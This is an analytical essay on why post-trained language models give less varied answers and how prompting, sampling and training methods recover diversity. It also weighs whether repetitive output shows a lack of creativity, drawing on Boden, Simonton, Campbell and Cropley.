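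The task also matters. Parikh cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that post-training narrows the probabilities most at the start of a reply. A one-word answer consists only of the start, so the census may exaggerate the narrowing in a story. Preference tuning played a much larger role in the hide-and-seek game than in one-word answers, although both tests used Tülu models.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model's outputs are more or less varied than a target set of texts. Some models were too varied and others not varied enough, and fine-tuning could bring both closer to the target. Training on examples with the desired variety can restore it, while training on examples in a single assistant style teaches the model that style.

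Mahapatra claims that tuning does not worsen stylistic repetition, based on 24 features such as headings, lists and stock phrases. The study found no statistically significant difference between four base models and their tuned versions. This is weak evidence, because a comparison of only four pairs could easily miss a real effect. In three of the pairs, the average overuse of these features more than doubled with tuning, and in one it rose about thirteenfold. The features also measure only style, so even a clear result would not show whether tuning reduces the variety of ideas.

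The most important difference between measures is whether they take quality into account. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted diversity only among outputs that met a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, were often less diverse by measures that ignored quality. By the paper's measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning.

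A made-up example illustrates the reversal. In 100 attempts each, a base model produces 80 different ideas, of which 20 are usable, and an assistant produces 30, of which 28 are usable. The assistant has more usable ideas despite having far fewer overall. The result depends on the threshold for "usable" and who sets it. A judge who wanted pleasant poems would discard much of the base model's work, including some of the poems that West and Potts's readers found most original.

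## Can prompting, sampling or training bring more diversity back?

An assistant that compares time to a river nine times in ten may be unable to produce many other metaphors, or it may be able to but rarely do so by default. Attempts to restore diversity help distinguish these cases. Changing the prompt or sampling settings leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model could already produce any answer that results. Further training changes the parameters, so its results show what a similar model can produce, but not whether the original could.

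### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but less coherent, as Shane found when GPT-4's drawing prompts broke down into invented words. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. At many points in a reply, a few sensible tokens hold most of the probability, and the other sensible tokens are scattered among a far larger number of senseless ones. A higher temperature therefore shifts probability from those few tokens mostly to senseless ones.

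Suppose a favourite token has a probability of 90%, ten sensible alternatives share 5%, and 5,000 senseless tokens share the other 5%. The temperature formula then gives these totals:

| Temperature | Favourite | Ten alternatives | 5,000 senseless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 8% | 65% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 91% |

The alternatives gain a little at first, but at a temperature of 2 they are less likely than they were at 1.

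In this example, keeping only the top eleven tokens would solve the problem, but real distributions are less tidy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues took candidate tokens from far down the ranking, had the model finish the reply from each one, and used another model to judge whether the result made sense. Sensible and senseless tokens alternated through much of the ranking, so any cutoff either removed sensible tokens or kept senseless ones. The losses also multiply over a reply. If a strict cutoff removes a fifth of the sensible continuations at each of ten positions, only about 11% of the sensible sequences (0.8^10) can still appear.

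This argument applies to every method that keeps the top of the ranking, including top-p and min-p. It is a better reason for pessimism about such filters than min-p's failure in the Artificial Hivemind study, since min-p may not increase diversity at all. Schaeffer and colleagues add that min-p's developers left out a third of the scores collected in their first human evaluation, and that their later evaluation also showed no advantage over ordinary sampling on reanalysis.

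### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated their metaphor experiment using five new versions of the request, with the same 15 models and 12 topics. One version only added the word "creative". Another told the model to consider what most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. The version with the largest effect began by telling the model it was "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés".

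| Measure | Original request | Poet persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |
| Effective rank, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 | +66% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | +19% |

Effective rank measures how many directions embeddings spread in, so it can rise when the same ideas appear in more varied language. Longer answers don't explain the rise, because the prompt wording with the largest gain also produced the shortest responses. The change in the number of ideas was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A sign test gives that value when eight of the twelve topics move one way and four the other. Ten topics would have had to move the same way to reach the usual threshold, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

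Some evidence suggests that the content changed. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. But the share of responses it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may contain new ideas that fit no common label, and others may be too vague to contain a clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the rewordings made the metaphors better or worse.

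When asked for something unusual, models can also converge on a new common answer. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The models gave 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but the top three accounted for 84% of the answers. Two answers drawn at random would match about 32% of the time, compared with about 70% for the plain request in the full census, where apple and mango dominate. The new wording therefore increased diversity, but asking for an unusual fruit is probably still a poor way to get one that other people don't.

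### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling alongside their theory about raters' taste for the familiar. The prompt asks for five responses in one reply, each with a stated probability. It tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution or, for rarer answers, only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The user can then read all five, or a program can pick one at random. The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they are not a reading of its actual token probabilities.

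The method is based on the idea that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but a typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out probabilities for the names of US states that were close to the names' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text. When asked directly for a state, it mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

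Measured with embeddings, verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. The difference can be one of plot. Asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," a model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

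| Task | One response per request | Five responses, no probabilities | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Simply asking for five outputs produced 93% of the gain for jokes but only 6% for stories, so the added instructions seem to matter for stories.

These scores partly measure variety within a reply. The embedding tests pooled 30 outputs per prompt, from six lists of five. If a model returned the same five jokes in every list, 83% of the pairs (24 of every 29) would still contain two different jokes. The model would look diverse by this measure, although every user would receive the same list.

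*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found little benefit from asking for probabilities. It used simple questions with many correct answers and counted how many a model could list. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones when the prompt just asked for all of them, but 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Some of the difference came from where the instructions were placed. When each request was in the system prompt, which sets a model's instructions before the user's message, the one with probabilities did slightly better for both models. Because the questions only required lists, the comparison doesn't contradict the result for stories.

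Quality fell somewhat when models had to write several responses at once, though less for larger models. Variants that had the model reason first, or continue over several turns, raised quality in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model through post-training. After preference tuning, poems requested directly kept 24% of the base model's diversity, while poems from verbalized sampling kept 67%. The tuned model could therefore still produce much of the variety that was missing from its responses to direct requests.

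In Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, the model first writes a random string of characters, then uses the string, rather than its own preferences, to work out which answer to give. Sakana AI reports that this brings reasoning models close to true random choice and that it beat other approaches on NoveltyBench. It did not help in an example from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), in which Qwen3-8B named a shade of blue 100 times. The model gave about 18 different shades by default and 16 with the random string. This may be because the string can only be used to select among options the model comes up with, although one prompt is little evidence against the method.

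### Rewarding rare answers that are also good

Ordinary preference tuning usually contrasts the best response in a set with the worst. If several responses are nearly as good as the best, the training gives them no credit. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed which pair the model learns from. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a set of responses to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
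2. Responses near the top of the range of scores form one pool, and those near the bottom form another. A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the range each pool takes in.
3. The program picks the most unusual response from the top pool, $y_c$, and the most common kind of response from the bottom pool, $y_r$. It can judge this by the model's own probability for the response or by how often its words appear in the set.
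4. Training makes $y_c$ more likely and $y_r$ less likely, using the same loss as direct preference optimisation:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's probability of $y_c$ relative to $y_r$ increases compared with the reference model's.

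Suppose a model compares time to a river (common, score 1.0), a rubber band (rare, 0.9) and money (common, 0.1), and also writes a line of gibberish (rare, 0). Ordinary tuning would reward the river and penalize the gibberish. With $\rho$ at 20%, DivPO rewards the rubber band and penalizes money. It doesn't penalize the gibberish, so the method could damage quality. In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this damage by adding pairs that contrasted valid outputs with invalid ones.

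In that experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. They report distinct values as a percentage of valid outputs. Converting the percentages to counts makes the models easier to compare, because fewer than half of the original model's outputs were valid.

| Model | Valid outputs | Distinct values per attribute, on average |
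|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | About 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4,551 | About 1,100 |
| The same Llama after ordinary preference tuning | 9,999 | About 850 |
| The same Llama after DivPO | 9,980 | About 5,400 |

A reward model rated the DivPO outputs as highly as the original ones. But names and cities are easy to vary, and the gains for fiction were smaller. Lanchantin and colleagues had each tuned model suggest keywords for stories, then had the original Llama write full paragraphs from them. With $\rho$ at 30%, the DivPO stories contained 15% more distinct words than those from ordinary preference tuning and scored 2% lower on quality. At 50%, they contained 30% more and scored 7% lower. Distinct words measure vocabulary, so these results don't show how much more the plots varied.

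*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a newer method, MoDA, that trains one model to answer in six numbered roles. Training rewards each role for the quality of its answer and for how far that answer is from the most similar of the other five. The distance reward applies only if the answer is good enough compared with the original model's answers to the same prompt, which stops the roles from earning it with irrelevant or malformed text. MoDA also penalizes answers that are too long or switch language, because either could increase measured distance without adding an idea.

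After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. Diversity measured with embeddings was 76% higher than with the best DivPO version, and average accuracy on general tests was 7 points higher. The embedding result isn't fully independent of the training, which rewards distance between embeddings. The count of shades is more convincing, though it covers only one prompt. Without a role number, the model answers in its standard way, so a user still has to ask for diversity.

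### Keeping the base model's variety

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to stop supervised fine-tuning from making outputs less varied. They first pretrained models on text with short tags before each passage, naming such things as its topic, location and characters. They then fine-tuned the models on examples containing a prompt, tags and a response, but trained them to predict only the response. The range of tags the models produced therefore stayed close to what it was after pretraining. When a user makes a request, the finished model writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

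The researchers measured the effect by having models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's setting, main character, genre and five other features, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary fine-tuning 6.88 and the tagged method 8.30. The tagged method recovered about 85% of the diversity lost in ordinary fine-tuning. When the tagged model answered without writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01, so most of the extra variety came from the choice of tags.

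This is better evidence of varied content than a count of words is, and the method caused little loss of ability. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the models were small, and one of the sample stories moves from soaring crime to an "alarming decline in the medical field" with no clear connection. The method also has to start in pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to a finished assistant. When Springer and colleagues skipped the tagged pretraining, the stories were nearly as uniform as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

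They also tested prompts on existing Llama and Qwen assistants. Having a model brainstorm before writing, or write several stories in one conversation, made the stories more diverse, but they were still less diverse than the base models' stories.

Another approach is to generate text with both the base model and the assistant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, built a program that switches between the two from token to token. In their best version, the assistant supplies punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, the program uses the base model when that model's most likely token has a low probability, which suggests several ways to continue, and uses the assistant otherwise. Raising the threshold for "low" gives the base model more of the text.

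The two models complement each other. On a set of real user requests, the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters produced 8.1 different answers in ten, but a reward model gave them an average quality score of only 1.3. The assistant produced 2.6 different answers with a score of 7.6. The switching program did not match both the base model's diversity and the assistant's quality, but it gave better combinations of the two than the prompting and decoding methods that Wang and colleagues compared it with. When its quality score matched min-p's, 15% of its output had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. Responses with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, so the responses below 0.6 probably differ in more than style.

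Four expert raters compared the program's answers with the assistant's on NoveltyBench. They judged the program's sets more diverse in content 77% of the time and rated their quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83. On the real user requests, the figure for content diversity was 58%. The raters agreed only modestly about diversity. A control that switched at random mostly varied the wording, and switching between two assistants gained little, which suggests that the base model supplied the new content.

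The base model contributed most at the start of a reply, when the text can still go in many directions. Giving it too much control sometimes made replies end early. The method also requires access to both models, which users of most commercial assistants don't have.

### Are the recovered answers new ideas?

An unchanged assistant produced both the story of the vanished woman and the story of the dying star, so default answers understate the range of ideas a model can produce. How much of that range a prompt can reach varies with the task. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the larger gains from rewording were mostly on measures that respond to wording as well as ideas. The fullest recovery of varied content, in Springer and colleagues' stories, required changes to pretraining.

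Most of these experiments compare models only with other models. In one exception, Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding whether to donate to a charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants, though the simulated replies remained harder to read than human ones. For fiction and metaphor, having models imitate the members of a group did not restore as much variety as a group of people would produce, and it is unknown whether any of the other methods would.

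A remedy that works for one user may also work less well once many people adopt it. If everyone gave their assistant the same poet persona, the images it produces most often could become as familiar as the river, just as durian became a standard example of an unusual fruit.

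## What do theories of creativity say about surprise and variation?

Prompts and training can make a model's answers more varied, but whether that makes the model more creative depends on what creativity requires. All the main theories require something new, and some also require surprise. One influential theory requires variation, but only in the creator's search for an idea, so the finished works don't have to differ from one another.

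### Originality and effectiveness

Psychologists usually define creativity as requiring both originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this "standard definition" in a 2012 article. Effectiveness means being good for some purpose, so a joke is effective if people laugh and a bridge if it carries traffic. This requirement excludes what Kant called "original nonsense".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), most definitions start from the product and count people as creative to the extent that they produce creative things. The standard definition therefore doesn't require variation, since a single poem can meet it even if the poet never writes another. It also doesn't list surprise as a separate condition, although some researchers treat "surprising" as part of the meaning of "original".

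The definition also doesn't specify what an idea must differ from. For language models, *Creative Priming* (2026) measures originality as a response's distance from a chosen reference set of responses, and effectiveness as the response's quality. As with surprisal, the originality score depends on the reference set. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* raises the related question of whether the definition needs a subjective judge.

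The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think the definition is too strict. They argue that an elaborate torture device that kills its victims before they suffer could be creative, despite being useless even to its maker. Other philosophers think the definition is too loose. Berys Gaut points out that a snowflake can be new and beautiful, but nobody calls it creative, because no agent made it.

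If creativity requires an agent, a model's variety may not matter. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a score that can include a factor for intentionality. They set this factor to zero for anything produced by AI alone, and because the factors are multiplied, the whole score is then zero. A model would score zero whether it gave the same metaphor a hundred times or a hundred different metaphors. This result comes entirely from an assumption about intention, so measuring the model's answers could not support or refute it.

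### Boden's three kinds of surprise

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden says creative ideas must be "new, surprising, and valuable". She distinguishes psychological creativity (P-creativity), where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity (H-creativity), where no one has had the idea before. In her example, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative unless someone led her to it.

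Two people who reach the same idea independently can therefore both be creative. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner says this is because neither copied the other, as with Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus. Models are harder to classify, because a model that compares sleep to knitting was probably trained on *Macbeth*. *Creative Priming* adopts P-creativity as its standard for models, but argues that the gap between what is new to a model and what is new to humanity is shrinking as models absorb more information. Its distance measure can also conflict with Boden's idea, because the girl's remark would score close to zero for originality if the reference set included *Macbeth*.

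Boden links three kinds of surprise to three ways of being creative:

- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The surprise is statistical, like that of a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby.
- **Exploring** finds something new within an existing style of thinking, such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. Boden compares this to a driver who leaves the motorway and discovers a village that was on the map all along.
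- **Transforming** changes the rules of the style, so that an idea that seemed impossible becomes possible. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

Surprisal measures the kind of surprise we feel when an outsider wins the Derby. At odds of 100 to 1, the win has a surprisal of about 6.7 bits. But we can't tell from a sentence's high surprisal whether it is merely odd or breaks a rule that everyone took for granted.

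*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. This definition leaves out surprise, which Boden lists as a condition elsewhere, though she still describes transformation as the most surprising form of creativity. She does not require variation in either text. Some of the art programs she discusses vary their own rules at random while a person picks the best images to breed from, but she suspects that people seldom combine ideas at random. She says computers can easily make new combinations, but it is hard to generate and prune them so that many are worth having.

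### Simonton's formula

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, makes surprise a condition in its own right. American patent law requires an invention to be new, useful and nonobvious. Simonton turns these criteria into three numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

$$C = (1 - p) \times u \times (1 - v)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the person comes up with the idea, $u$ is its usefulness, given as the probability that it passes selection, and $v$ is how strongly the person expected it to be useful before trying it. Novelty is $1 - p$ and surprise is $1 - v$. Because novelty, usefulness and surprise are multiplied, an idea that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. If they were added, an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would get a high score just for being original.

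Suppose a cook has run out of eggs and thinks of whipping the water from a tin of chickpeas instead. The idea had only a 10% chance of occurring to the cook, and its usefulness is 0.9. The table compares a cook who learned at school that this works with one who doesn't know whether it will. It also includes a more common idea.

| Idea | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, and the cook knows it works | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
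| Rare, and the cook doesn't know | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Common, and the cook doesn't know | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The first cook's idea is as rare and useful as the second's, but its score is a ninth of the second's and lower than the common idea's. This case is unusual because people usually think of something more often when they know that it works.

Simonton's "surprise" is therefore different from surprisal. The two rare ideas have the same surprisal, 3.3 bits, because surprisal depends only on $p$, which Simonton uses to define novelty. A researcher can estimate $p$ for a model by sampling it many times, but can't infer anything that corresponds to $v$ from the answers.

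The formula also means that identical products can get different creativity scores. In the 1870s, two inventors, Hesse and Pelton, independently designed the same water wheel for California's gold mines. Hesse saw it as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier invention and didn't bother to seek a patent. Pelton got the idea from a chance observation of splashing water. Simonton counts the wheel as more creative for Pelton than for Hesse.

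Simonton writes that a highly useful idea remains creative even if it was fairly probable, because $C$ approaches 1 as $v$ approaches 0. This goes further than the formula allows, since an idea with a $p$ of 0.6 can never score above 0.4. Under this definition, a creator's most predictable ideas score lower no matter how surprising their success is.

### Blind variation and selective retention

The strongest argument that creators need variation comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A creator produces several ideas without knowing which will work, tests them and keeps the useful ones. In Simonton's version, a search is "sighted" if the creator thinks of an idea because of what they already know about its usefulness, and "blind" otherwise. A blind search can be systematic rather than random,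 as when someone tries every key on a ring in order.

Simonton derives the need for such a search from his formula. A high score requires a low $v$, and a creator with a low $v$ can't tell whether an idea is useful without trying it.

Trying a variety of ideas raises the chance of finding one that works. If each untested idea has an independent 5% chance of working, someone who tries ten different ideas has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), while someone who tries the same idea ten times still has a 5% chance. But this is variety among the candidates in one search. An inventor may test a hundred designs and publish one, so a set of finished answers doesn't show how varied the search behind each answer was.

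Critics have disputed the theory for decades. Simonton accepts that Campbell's account of blindness was vague, and he adopts a definition from Kronfeldner, one of these critics. She proposed that "blind" should mean what "undirected" means for variation in evolutionary biology, and thought this gave a decisive argument against the theory. She also argued that blindness does not come in degrees, but Simonton replies that ideas, unlike mutations, can be partly blind, as when someone has a hunch. He says her argument holds only if ideas must work exactly like mutations, which Campbell never claimed.

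Another difficulty is that creators know a great deal about their subjects, as Kekulé did when he tried out molecular shapes. Simonton grants that expertise supplies the materials and helps people judge the results, but he argues that an idea derived entirely from expertise would be obvious. In support, he cites studies finding that creative people tend to read widely and have interests far from their own field. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that the wider interests produced the ideas.

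Simonton's proof that creative ideas need testing depends on his definition of creativity, which gives no credit to ideas whose usefulness the creator already knew. Someone who prefers the standard definition can therefore reject the proof. Simonton replies that the standard definition leads to a paradox, since it gives the highest scores to improbable but very useful ideas, and a creator who knew how useful they were would not have found them improbable.

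Two of the theory's critics, Kronfeldner and Gaut, agree with part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hold that creativity requires spontaneity, which means that the creator can't fully foresee the result. A creator who lacks this foresight has to test an idea but doesn't need to have many, because a single uncertain idea may succeed by luck. Varied candidates make success more likely, but no theory described here shows that every creative act needs them.

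### What divergent-thinking tests predict

Psychologists built divergent-thinking tests to measure the ability to give many different answers to an open question, such as how a brick could be used in unusual ways. Tests of semantic distance draw on a 1962 theory by Sarnoff Mednick, who thought that creative people connect remote ideas. In his terms, someone with a "steep" hierarchy of associations has a few strong, stereotyped ones, while someone with a "flat" hierarchy has many of similar strength. Mednick thought flat hierarchies favoured creativity, but he made an exception for people whose strongest associations are unusual. Under that exception, a model that always answers "gouda" when asked to name a cheese could count as creative even though its answer never varies.

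*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the tests predict people's creative achievements poorly. Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate at about 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternate Uses Task. In two meta-analyses, Alternate Uses scores correlated at only about 0.17 and 0.22 with the creative achievements people reported. Squaring these correlations shows that the test accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation in reported achievement.

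A test that works for people may fail for models, which can score high in other ways. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words with distant embeddings. It scored 94.1 on the Divergent Association Task, while people averaged 78.4 and models 81.1.

Schapiro and colleagues checked whether the tests carry over to language models by giving several of them to 55 assistants and comparing the scores with the assistants' results on other benchmarks. They also used a test of knowledge and reasoning to measure general ability, and removed the part of each benchmark result that it could explain. The table shows the correlations for the Divergent Association Task.

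| Benchmark | Correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, ranked by users (Chatbot Arena) | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Creative writing, judged by a model (EQ-Bench) | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Creative writing, judged by several models (Mazur) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Diversity of answers (Artificial Hivemind queries) | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Utility score (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The test's correlations with creative writing are all statistically significant, but its two correlations with diversity are not. The test therefore has some validity for models, but only for the quality of individual pieces of writing. Some comparisons covered fewer than 25 models, so they could have missed a modest link with diversity. The Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that connects three others (such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake"), did worse. Its correlations with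 creative writing were no longer significant after controlling for general ability.

Schapiro and colleagues distinguish "point creativity", the ability to connect distant ideas in one response, from "distributional creativity", the ability to give different responses each time. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the Divergent Association Task, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. In a comparison of five base models with their tuned versions, tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. The scores alone would suggest that tuning had made these models more creative.

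Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025), in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, warn that both the high originality and the low variety measured in models' longer answers may partly reflect the style of those answers. Nakajima and colleagues also caution that their version of the word test, which adds a cue, captures only one component of creativity.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argued in 2025 that the way language models work puts a mathematical limit on their creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the argument with the opening "The cat sat on the". "Mat" is a probable next word, so it is effective but not novel. "Growling cloud" is improbable, so it is novel but makes little sense. Cropley scores creativity as effectiveness times novelty and treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness.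 If effectiveness equals the probability $p$ and novelty equals $1 - p$, then

$$C = p(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

A square is never negative, so the score can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. Cropley places this value at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but an LLM "never will."

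The algebra is correct, but a token's probability is a poor measure of effectiveness. The probabilities at each point in a text add up to one, so at most one token there could be more than half effective. If a hundred names would suit a lighthouse keeper in a story equally well, their average effectiveness could be no higher than 0.01. Probability also changes with the temperature setting, but a lower temperature doesn't make "apple" a better answer.

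The formula works no better for whole texts, whose probability shrinks as tokens are added. If ten tokens each have a probability of one half, each gets the maximum score of 0.25, but the sentence they form has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a score of about 0.001. By this measure, almost any long text would be completely novel and useless. If the formula applies only to single tokens, it can't score a plot or an argument.

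The formula would put the same limit on human writing. A program can look up a model's probability for every word in *Macbeth*, and no word could score above 0.25. Human works can score higher only if someone judges their novelty and effectiveness separately, and judges can do the same for a model's work.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied creativity in individual expressions. Twenty-six professional writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and passages by two earlier Olmo models. They marked whether each expression made sense, fitted its context and seemed novel, and expressions that met all three conditions counted as creative. The researchers then measured how rare each expression's wording was in the models' training text.

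The odds that an expression was rated creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the rarity of its wording. But about 91% of the expressions in the rarest quarter were not rated creative, and about 25% of those rated creative had more predictable wording than average. One of these was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A reader admired it for its foreshadowing, which depends on the passage rather than on the rarity of the words.

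Saakyan and colleagues' results give Cropley's argument some support. In the Olmo models' text, rarer wording was less likely to fit its context, while human text showed no such pattern. In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, an expression's odds of being creative were about half those in human writing. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) also reports a trade-off between originality and usefulness in answers to the Alternate Uses Task, with a correlation of −0.49 between the two ratings.

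But Cropley's formula holds only if the correlation between originality and usefulness is −1. With a correlation of −0.49 and bell-shaped ratings, about 0.9% of answers would still be in the top fifth for both, compared with 4% if the two were unrelated.

Cropley's ceiling of 0.25 doesn't mean a quarter of human ability. If works had originality and usefulness ratings spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, about 60% of them would score below 0.25 when the two ratings were multiplied. Kim and Runco point out that multiplying two middling ratings of 0.5 gives 0.25, which looks low. They prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which gives 0.5. Changing to the geometric mean would not remove the ceiling, since it would raise the scores of human works too.

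Dolan also notes that the inverse relation is a simplification and that the analysis assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling. Most of the published reactions in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* came from people in marketing and consulting, so they carry little weight as expert criticism. But one of these people, the chief executive James Lei, described creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose", and the formula leaves out selection. If 0.9% of a model's drafts were both highly original and highly useful, 200 independent drafts would include at least one such draft more than 80% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise it, and the drafts would have to differ, because 200 copies of the same draft would offer no better chance than one.

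## Does repetitive output show that a model lacks creativity?

The argument from repetitive answers to limited creativity has three premises:

1. Given the same open request, models' outputs vary less than people's.
2. A model's default outputs reveal the range of ideas it can reach.
3. Creativity requires a wide range of ideas.

Experiments that compare people with models mostly support the first premise but provide little evidence on the other two, which researchers often leave unstated. Patel and colleagues, for example, measured rising similarity between different companies' models and inferred that models are "becoming less creative". Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious. They treat the spread of embeddings as a stand-in for the qualities readers care about, and leave open whether it matches what people value as creativity.

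### Do default answers reveal a model's range?

A model that answers the same question in fifty separate conversations is like a novelist who is asked fifty times for a metaphor about time and forgets each occasion before the next. The novelist might compare time to a tide in all fifty answers. That would show a strong preference for the tide, but it wouldn't show that the novelist had no other ideas. To find that out, the questioner would have to let the novelist remember the first answer and then ask for a different one.

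At a temperature of 1, a model might compare time to a river in 60% of its responses and to a thief in the other 40%. At a temperature of 0, it would compare time only to a river, although its parameters would be the same. A model's default outputs therefore don't reveal everything it can produce.

Samples also miss rare ideas. An idea with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer will be absent from fifty answers about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$).

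The metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected show that a single answer can leave out many alternatives a model could produce. Together, their 750 responses compare time to 37 different things, but 26 of these appear only in responses that list several metaphors. Responses with a single metaphor usually compared time to a river, yet the few models that wrote lists could produce many other metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the other models could produce them too.

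A defender of the argument can reply that not every idea a model can be prompted to produce should count as one it "can reach". If a user asks for a comparison between time and a sandwich, the model will write one, but the idea is the user's. A fair test of a model's range would therefore count only ideas that were not in the request. Prompts that don't supply the ideas, such as a request for five answers with their probabilities, have recovered much of the variety missing from default answers, but not all of it. Even when models imitated a whole group of people, their metaphors varied less than the group's.

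The premise is therefore false as stated, but even with help, a model's range may still be narrower than that of a group of people. Matching a group is a demanding standard, since no single novelist has the range of a hundred people either. A model's creativity would be better judged by comparing its range with one person's, but few experiments come close to doing this.

### Does creativity require a range?

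How much creators resemble one another is a poor measure of how creative each one is. Suppose a machine makes an exact copy, memories included, of a composer who is about to write a symphony. The two then write the same excellent symphony in separate rooms. Their work has no diversity as a set, but each of them worked exactly as the original would have worked alone, and a copy in the next room can't have made either less creative.

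The example applies to language models only in part. It assumes that the symphony is new, but whether a model's output is new is often disputed. If both composers had written down a tune they heard as children, memory would explain why their work matched. Models that learned from much the same text may produce similar outputs for the same reason.

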